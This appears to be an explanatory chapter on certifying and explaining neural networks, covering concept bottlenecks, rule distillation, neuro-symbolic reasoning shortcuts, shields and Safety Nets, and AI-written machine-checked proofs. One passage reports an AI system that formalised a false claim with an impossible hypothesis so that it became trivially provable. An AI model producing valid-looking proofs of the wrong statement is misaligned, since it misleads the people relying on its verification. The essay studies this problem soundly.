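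Leakage could explain why the car drives just as well even though it depends entirely on such poor concepts. The exact scores may carry information that the concepts' names don't describe. A few reliable concepts, such as the car's speed, may also be enough to choose between paths. Kenny and colleagues did not test for leakage, so their description of the explanations as "causally faithful" needs some care. The scores do determine which path the planner chooses, but a concept's name may not describe everything its score represents.

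The explanations were nevertheless useful on a private test track, where the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone. The safety driver assumed the cone was the cause. But the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" rose sharply just before each stop, although no vehicle was there. The car still stopped in the same place after the researchers removed the cone.

In another test, the car reliably stopped for a cyclist, but the cyclist score stayed below 1 per cent. The driver noticed this and became more cautious. The researchers later found that the planner had never received information about cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist. A separate emergency system had stopped the car.

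This case contradicts the claim in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it. CW-Net explains the planner, not the emergency brake or the perception software. A third test, with parked cars, used a different version whose concept scores did not affect the driving, so the result is not evidence for or against the bottleneck design.

They also tested the explanations on a larger group of 99 people online, using recordings from public roads in Las Vegas. About half the participants saw the concept scores, and the rest saw the car's speed and steering. In surprising situations, those who saw the concepts predicted the car's behaviour better, by about 0.6 standard deviations. In ordinary situations, they understood its behaviour about 0.5 standard deviations less well. That difference was not statistically significant, but it would matter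 if it were real, because most driving is routine. A person was driving during these recordings while CW-Net ran in the background, so the researchers had to pick moments when the human driving resembled the planner's.

A concept layer helps a certifier mainly by providing something to test between the input and the final decision. A requirement could state how often the system must recognise a nearby cyclist, and CW-Net's score for that concept would have failed that requirement before the car reached the track. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* suggests that engineers could use such findings to fix the planner. How the network arrives at each concept score remains opaque.

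People also have to choose the concepts and label the examples. This is manageable for ten driving situations, but a language model that writes about any subject would need far more concepts. The weight-sparse transformers described earlier avoid this problem because they have restricted connections and don't require anyone to name concepts in advance.

### Comparison with stored examples

Prototype models, such as the bird classifier that Rudin describes, replace named concepts with stored examples, so nobody has to label any concepts. The classifier scores how closely a new photograph resembles each example and uses a weighted sum of the scores to decide on the species.

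The explanation works only if people judge similarity by the same features the network uses. A birdwatcher who sees two throats side by side may assume the network matched their colour, when it matched their texture or the leaves behind them. Developers can test this by asking people to rank the same pairs by similarity, or by changing one property, such as colour, and checking whether the network's similarity score changes.

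In the pneumonia network, a prototype that showed the metal token would have made the shortcut obvious. But the network could also identify the hospital from most regions of those X-rays, often from differences a person wouldn't notice. A prototype model could therefore match two patches of lung because they came from the same hospital, and a radiologist would see only a plausible comparison. Certifiers would have the same difficulty, because they couldn't tell from a set of example pictures which other pictures the network would treat as similar.

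### Rules that imitate a network

Developers can also train an ordinary network first and then train a readable model to imitate it. Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, do this with rules of the form "if these conditions hold, predict this class". Their method works as follows:

1. They train a small network on medical data and record its answer for each patient.
2. A program creates 100 sets of rules and measures how often each set gives the same answer as the network.
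3. It combines and randomly alters the best sets to produce new ones, and repeats this for 200 generations.
4. In one version, it also favours sets with fewer conditions.

The table shows that version's results on three datasets. The researchers trained each network on patients whose measurements fell in the middle 90 per cent of the range, then also tested it on patients with more extreme values. The figures in all but the last column are percentages of correct predictions, averaged over ten runs.

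| Dataset | Network, typical patients | Rules, typical patients | Network, extreme values | Rules, extreme values | Conditions in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 97.9 | 96.1 | 88.7 | 93.7 | 1.9 |
| Heart disease | 88.0 | 86.8 | 74.4 | 83.1 | 6.5 |
| Diabetes | 72.6 | 71.6 | 69.7 | 70.7 | 13.9 |

The rules were slightly less accurate than the network on typical patients and more accurate on unusual ones. This advantage did not appear in every test. When the training data covered the middle 95 per cent, the breast cancer network correctly classified 98.7 per cent of the patients with extreme values, and the rules 93.0 per cent.

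The figure that matters depends on how a hospital uses the rules. If the rules replace the network, the hospital needs to know only how accurate they are, and their explanations will be faithful because the rules make the decision. If the hospital keeps the network and uses the rules to describe it, it needs to know how often the two agree, which Kodavanti and colleagues don't report separately. For typical heart patients, the network was wrong 12.0 per cent of the time and the rules 13.2 per cent. The two would disagree on only 1.2 per cent of patients if the rules repeated all the network's mistakes, but on 25.2 per cent if they had no mistakes in common.

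Higher accuracy can even make the rules a worse description of the network. For heart patients with extreme values, the rules were right 8.7 percentage points more often than the network, so the two must have disagreed on at least 8.7 per cent of these patients. A doctor who used the rules to explain the network's decisions would be wrong in the cases where they disagreed.

If the aim is to replace the network with readable rules, the network may not be needed. Kodavanti and colleagues also evolved rules directly from the original data. Rules evolved to imitate the network were more accurate than these in 15 of 18 comparisons when the program ignored the number of conditions, but in only 8 of 18 when it favoured short rules. This supports Rudin's advice to look for a readable model from the start, at least for small medical datasets like these.

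Imitation is more useful when the original data are unavailable. The researchers generated random patients, recorded the network's answers and evolved rules from those. On typical patients, the rules were between 1.5 and 10.1 percentage points less accurate than the network. An outside auditor could do the same with any network they can run, though the random patients may include combinations of measurements that no real patient has.

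*Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) uses an explainable boosting machine, rather than a set of rules, to imitate a control system for wind turbines. Experts can then add or remove terms so that the model fits their knowledge of the field. The edited model is easier to justify but may be less accurate.

A certifier would find a short set of rules much easier to examine than the network it came from. Structural coverage would become meaningful again, because each rule is a separate decision in the code. A patient could also check which rule applied to them. But the thresholds in the rules would still come from data, so tracing them to a written requirement would be as hard as before. Some conditions may be hard to read, because the program can multiply a measurement by a constant or raise it to a power. Like additive models, the method needs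 data whose columns already have a meaning.

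## Systems that join networks to symbolic parts

Rules and additive models need inputs that already mean something, so they can't work directly from camera images or sound. A hybrid system uses a neural network for the part of a job that needs one and symbolic or conventionally programmed components for the rest. How developers connect them determines which components people have to trust.

### A network perceives and rules decide

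Suppose a car follows two rules:

1. If there is a pedestrian in the road or a red light, stop.
2. Otherwise, go.

A network turns each camera image into the two facts that the rules need. One night the light is green and a pedestrian in a dark coat steps into the road. The network outputs "no pedestrian" and "no red light", so rule 2 applies and the car goes. This decision follows from the rules and the network's output, and a printed trace would show how the car reached it, but the decision is wrong because one of the two facts is false.

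An investigator could find the false fact in minutes, which would be much harder with a single network that turned images directly into steering. But finding out why the network missed the pedestrian would be no easier. If the network misses 2 per cent of pedestrians, the car will fail to stop for 2 per cent of those who step out at a green light, however good or carefully checked the rules are.

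Developers can at least calculate how perception errors affect the whole system. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, did this for an experimental system that steers aircraft along taxiways. A Boeing network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's heading from camera images, and a conventional controller steers. The method works as follows:

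1. An expert lists the conditions that matter, such as bright and dark.
2. For each condition, the researchers run the network on labelled images and count how often each true state leads to each estimate.
3. They combine these frequencies with a model of the controller and the aircraft's motion. This gives the probability of moving from any state to any other in one step.
4. From these probabilities, they calculate how likely the aircraft is to stray too far from the centre line.

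TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly for 91.25 per cent of bright images but only 53.87 per cent of dark ones. If three wrong estimates in a row would take the aircraft off the line, the chance of any given three doing so is about 0.07 per cent in bright light (0.0875³) and about 10 per cent in the dark (0.4613³). A calculation based on one average accuracy would hide this difference.

The method works for networks of any size because it uses only their outputs. However, it assumes that each error is independent of earlier ones, given the aircraft's state. A shadow that causes an error in one image will probably still be there in the next, so several errors in a row may be much more likely than calculated.

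### Right answers from wrong facts

Labelling every pedestrian and red light in thousands of images is expensive, so developers often label only the correct action. They keep the rules fixed and train the network until the rules give the right actions. The network may then learn to misidentify what is in an image in ways that still lead to the right action, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as an assignment of concepts that fits the training data as well as possible but doesn't match the true concepts.

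*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same traffic rule as an example. A network could report a red light whenever the image contains either a red light or a pedestrian. The car would always stop when it should, but when it stopped for a pedestrian, it would give a non-existent red light as the reason.

Counting the possibilities shows how little the actions reveal:

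| What is really there | Reports that lead to the right action |
|---|---|
| Neither | Neither |
| Red light only | Red light, pedestrian, or both |
| Pedestrian only | Red light, pedestrian, or both |
| Both | Red light, pedestrian, or both |

A network can therefore respond to the four scenes in 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways that always produce the right action, but only one of the 27 identifies the facts correctly. Testing the car's actions under the original rules can't show which one the network uses.

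The difference becomes dangerous if the rules change. Marconato and colleagues add an exception that lets the car proceed in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. A network that reports pedestrians as red lights would then send the car towards them in an emergency. Of the 27 ways, 15 would do this in at least one scene. A proof that the car always stops when the network reports a pedestrian would also be unhelpful if "pedestrian" in the proof didn't correspond to people in the road.

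More training on the same kind of labels doesn't solve the problem. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) shows that, in general, labels for the final answer are not enough to identify the correct concepts. Suppose a system learns to read handwritten digits only from sums, and its examples are 0 + 6 = 6 and 4 + 6 = 10. It could read 0 as 1, and both 4 and 6 as 5, and still get both sums right. But it would then get 6 for 0 + 4. Adding the example 0 + 0 = 0 would force it to read 0 correctly, and therefore 6 and 4 as well.

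Better examples can thus remove some shortcuts, and labelling a few concepts directly also helps. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) compares each new image with a handful of labelled ones and reports significantly better concepts on several tasks, including one with real driving images. Developers can also restrict what each part of the network receives. If one detector receives only the traffic light and another only the road, only the correct one of the 27 ways of reporting the facts remains possible. But this requires knowing in advance where each object will appear in the image.

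Many developers would not notice a reasoning shortcut, because common tests measure only the final answer. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) provides tasks that also measure the quality of the concepts and include unfamiliar data. A system can perform well even when its concepts are poor. The self-driving system CW-Net, which uses a concept bottleneck instead of logical rules, drove almost exactly like the original planner despite poor concept detection. Its developers had trained it with concept labels, so labels alone don't guarantee good concepts.

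### A network acts and a simpler part guards it

In another design, a network chooses actions and a simpler part can stop them. A *runtime monitor* watches the system and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. A *shield* checks each action before the system carries it out and replaces any that would break a safety rule. A *fallback controller* is a simple program that takes over when the main controller can't be relied on.

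Suppose a network steers a warehouse robot, and a shield allows it to keep moving only if the distance d to the nearest obstacle satisfies

d > v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is the robot's speed, t its reaction time and a its braking rate. At 2 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and braking of 2 metres per second squared, the robot needs 1 + 1 = 2 metres to stop. Engineers can prove that a robot obeying this rule never hits a stationary obstacle, whatever the network does. They don't have to understand a single weight.

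The proof still depends on assumptions about the world. On a wet floor that halved the braking rate, the robot would need 3 metres to stop. On a dry floor, a person walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second would cover 2.25 metres while it stopped, so the shield would need a limit of 4.25 metres. If the laser sensor missed a glass door, the shield would use the wrong distance.

Shields also have drawbacks. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) point out in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* that checking every action takes time, and that a safe replacement action may be bad for the task. For example, the robot might stop safely at every narrow doorway and never deliver anything.

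The FEARL system reduces the need for a shield by splitting the network in two. A large controller interprets images and instructions and passes a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1, to a small safety network. The safety network also receives simple measurements, such as 11 laser distances, and chooses the final action. It has only two layers of 32 units, so a verifier can look for regions of its inputs where it never chooses a forbidden action, whatever numbers the controller sends. In those regions, the controller can't cause a forbidden action even if it has completely misread the scene, so the shield needs to check actions only outside them.

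Corsi and colleagues report no safety violations in three simulated settings, with few interventions and small losses in performance. They also transferred one system to a physical robot without retraining it. However, the guarantee is statistical. With a chosen level of confidence, at most a chosen fraction of the certified region is unsafe.

Both the robot's shield and FEARL rely on rules that simple sensors can check. A rule against hitting an obstacle needs only a distance measurement, but a rule about giving way to pedestrians requires the guard to recognise pedestrians, which brings back the original problem. A guard also needs a safe alternative to the action it blocks. A warehouse robot can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight can't, and a car that stops suddenly on a freeway may cause a crash.

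### Safety Nets

A guard can do more when engineers know the right answer for every input, as they do for the collision-avoidance system ACAS X, whose advice they have already calculated. But that advice is hard to store. According to Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, the raw calculations take up hundreds of gigabytes. Even after being reduced about 180-fold, the horizontal table exceeds 2 GB and would need at least 4 GiB of memory to run, while a current flight management computer has about 512 MB.

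The researchers, from the German Aerospace Center, use a network to compress the table and a second, much smaller table to correct the network's mistakes. They call the combination a Safety Net, and build it as follows:

1. They train a network on every entry in the original table. They keep no entries back for testing, because the aim is to memorise a known table, not to predict new cases.
2. They run the trained network on every entry and compare its advice with the table's.
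3. Wherever the two differ, they store the input and the correct advice in a lookup table.
4. In flight, the program rounds the current measurements to the nearest entry and checks the lookup table first. If the entry is there, the program gives the stored advice. Otherwise, it uses the network's.

They tested this on HCAS and VCAS, two simplified, open-source systems inspired by early prototypes of ACAS X. HCAS tells pilots when to turn, and VCAS tells them when to climb or descend. Each uses several networks, one for each combination of circumstances such as the previous advice.

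| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the original table | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the lookup table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

For VCAS, the networks are right about 98 per cent of the time, but the remaining 2 per cent, about 800,000 entries, takes up almost all the memory. Christensen and colleagues estimate that storing these entries more compactly would reduce total memory to about 20 MiB. Both systems give advice in less than a ten-thousandth of a second on a workstation, far faster than the one update a second that ACAS X requires.

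The totals are about 860 and 18 times smaller than the 4 GiB needed for ACAS X. This comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the simplified systems cover far fewer situations. HCAS, for example, assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. A plain list with one byte of advice per entry would take only about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the Safety Nets take. The full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion entries for each network to learn, so compression could matter much more there, but nobody knows yet how large its Safety Net would be. Christensen and colleagues describe their results as a demonstration of the method, not an estimate for the real system.

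The method is useful for certification whatever these sizes are. EASA asks applicants to quantify how well a network will perform on new inputs, and the grid of entries contains none. Even a poor network would produce a correct system, though with a larger lookup table. The engineers still have to trust the original table and the program that rounds and looks up the measurements. They also have to make sure that the aircraft's computer gives the same results as the one used for the comparison, because processors can round differently. At the speed measured on a workstation, running all 36.5 million VCAS entries takes about half an hour, so they could reasonably repeat the comparison on the aircraft's hardware.

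The guarantee covers only the grid points. HCAS divides the full circle of directions into steps of about 9 degrees, so it treats an aircraft at 13 degrees as if it were at 9. The original tables interpolate between neighbouring entries instead, and might give different advice. An earlier Safety Net proved agreement over continuous regions, but for a more restricted set of encounters. The new version has not yet been extended to cover the gaps.

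A Safety Net also requires a complete specification, because engineers can list a network's mistakes only if they know the right answer for every input. The method can therefore make up for an incomplete specification only when little is missing from it. Engineers could not list every mistake for pedestrian detection. Even a tiny image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades of grey, has about 10^24,082 possible versions, and nobody has written down which of them contain a pedestrian.

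### A network proposes and a checker decides

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one, so a system can use a network that makes many mistakes, provided that a reliable program rejects them. Trinh, Wu and colleagues at Google DeepMind and New York University described an early success, AlphaGeometry, in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (2024). AlphaGeometry combined a language model with a symbolic engine that derives new facts about a figure from known ones.

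The engine can't add new points to the figure, and many proofs need one. Suppose it has to prove that a triangle ABC with equal sides AB and AC also has equal angles at B and C. The language model might suggest D, the midpoint of BC. The triangles ABD and ACD then have three matching sides, so the engine can conclude that their angles match, including those at B and C. If the model suggests a useless point, the engine finds no proof and the model tries again.

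On 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the symbolic engine alone solved 14. Combined with the language model, it solved 25, close to the average gold medallist. The language model helped by suggesting which of the endless possible constructions to try. Readers had to trust only the engine and the translation of each problem into the engine's language. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis divided the work between Claude and Lean's kernel in the same way, on a far larger scale.

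Programmers can use this arrangement too, by having AI write a proof that ordinary software meets its specification. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this is one of the best uses for language models, because it doesn't matter if they produce nonsense. The checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model has to try again. Such proofs used to take a huge amount of work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, whose verification took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

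### What the proofs about 123 libraries cover

The cost has since fallen sharply. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that "fuzzes" software, running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to try to make it crash.

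The researchers turned each fuzz test into a mathematical statement that the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check for every input below 64 MB. Claude then wrote a proof, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, accepted or rejected it. The proofs are about the compiled machine code, so a fault in the compiler can't invalidate them. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that they total about 180 million lines.

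OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, adds that the work uncovered hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. Claude also wrote fixes for them, so some of the proofs apply to repaired code. Claude separately proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression method, follows the published standard.

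The zlib result establishes much more about the software than the other proofs do. Those proofs show only that a program never crashes, and such a program could still turn every photograph into a blank square. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists further limits. The proofs cover 239 ways of calling the libraries, and other uses may still contain bugs. They also assume a program that does one thing at a time, carries all its code with it, and runs on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor under Linux.

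Most people run these libraries on other processors, usually x86 or ARM, as Leip (2026) notes in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. Leip's team has proved a security property of a complete x86 program, from when Linux starts it until it ends. The proof assumes one specific processor and a system that always grants the program's requests for memory. It does not rule out a crash during startup.

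Google DeepMind has applied similar methods to the encryption code behind the messaging app Signal. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved properties of this code, including that stealing current keys doesn't expose earlier messages. Their AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof for ARM machine code. People have to trust about 26,000 lines, which describe the processor and the properties. At a minute per line and 40 hours a week, reading those lines would take about 11 weeks, and reading the proof about 52 years.

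These results certify the finished program and prove nothing about Claude or DeepMind's agents. The proofs would be just as strong if the networks that wrote them were completely opaque. The method doesn't certify a pedestrian detector, because in that case the network itself is what needs certifying.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

A proof checker can establish that a proof is valid, but not that the proved statement is the one people need. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an AI system that had to translate a deliberately false claim into Lean: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The system's version required x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and any conclusion follows from an impossible condition, so the false claim became provable.

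Tolmach and Klaus also cite tests in which leading language models wrote formal descriptions of existing software. The descriptions scored nearly 100 per cent for correct syntax but only about 46 per cent for agreement with the actual code. In another study, 89.5 per cent of an AI agent's formal statements passed Lean's checks, but only 60.5 per cent had the intended meaning. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in stressing how hard verification is, but other researchers made these measurements.

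Proofs about compiled code avoid the mismatch between description and software because they start from the program itself. People still have to decide what the program should do. Existing fuzz tests could serve this purpose in the 123-library proofs, while people guided and approved the specifications for the Signal proofs. As proofs become easier to produce, experts will spend more of their time on these decisions.

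### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this approach from programs to AI systems that act in the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, whose co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, set out the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It needs three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable
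- a *verifier*, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't

For the warehouse robot, the world model would include the floor, the brakes and how people move, and the specification might limit the probability of a collision to one in a million per hour. The network that steers the robot could stay opaque, which the proposal's supporters see as its main attraction, because testing can't establish such low failure rates and nobody can yet fully explain a large network.

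The main objection concerns the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that a proof about the physical world can be no better than the model and measurements behind it, and that for most serious AI risks neither is likely to be good enough. Even for the robot's braking rule, a wet floor can make the model wrong. A model for an AI that advises on drug design would have to describe human biology, and one for an AI that talks to millions of people would have to describe how they react. The specification is also a problem, because "harm" is even harder to define than "pedestrian".

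Supporters answer that a world model can allow for a range of possibilities instead of predicting exactly what will happen. For example, it can include every braking rate between the wettest floor and the driest, and the proof can cover all of them. A monitor can also switch the system to a safe mode if measurements fall outside the model. This is a good answer for robots and power stations, where engineers know roughly which quantities matter. It is much weaker where the model may omit something important, because widening the range for known quantities doesn't help, and a monitor can't measure something nobody thought of. If the model is very cautious, the verifier may also be unable to approve any useful action.

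In 2024 the British research agency ARIA launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme based on these ideas. The proof-writing part of the proposal has since advanced faster than many people expected, as the results on 123 libraries and Signal show. But the "world" in both cases is a processor, and its makers publish exactly what each instruction does. For machines that move among people, the nearest equivalents are still systems like FEARL, with a few laser distance readings, or the taxiing aircraft, with its measured error rates. The proposal is therefore already practical for much ordinary software, but is still at the research stage for general-purpose AI.

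### How the arrangements compare

| | Network perceives, rules decide | Network acts, a simpler part guards | Network proposes, a checker decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| People must trust | The network's facts and the rules | The guard, its sensors and its safe alternative | The checker, the specification and the model of the machine |
| Hardest to scale | Labels for concepts, and rules for unusual cases | Safety rules that need more than simple measurements | Writing and reviewing specifications |
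| Can be explained | Every step after perception | Why the guard intervened, but not why the network chose an action | Every step of the finished proof or program |
| Can be certified | The rules fully, perception mainly through testing | The guard, or every grid point of a Safety Net | The finished program, whatever network wrote it |

A checker gives the strongest guarantee because a bad proposal only wastes time. It works only when success can be tested precisely and there is time to try again. A car approaching a pedestrian meets neither condition, so it needs a network whose first answer is usually right and a guard that can limit the damage when it is wrong.

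A guard is probably the easiest part to approve, since it can be small and conventionally programmed. It doesn't yet make the network beside it easier to approve, because EASA and the FAA don't lower a network's required level just because another part of the system monitors it. A Safety Net does better because its lookup table corrects every known disagreement, rather than only limiting the consequences.

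Decisions are easier to explain for the bank than for the carmaker, because a loan application already consists of meaningful facts. If the bank only wants to apply its three loan rules, AI could write a program and a proof that the program follows them, and a refused applicant could still see which rule decided the case. But if the bank wants to predict who will repay, no specification lists the right answers, so a checker has nothing to compare the predictions with.
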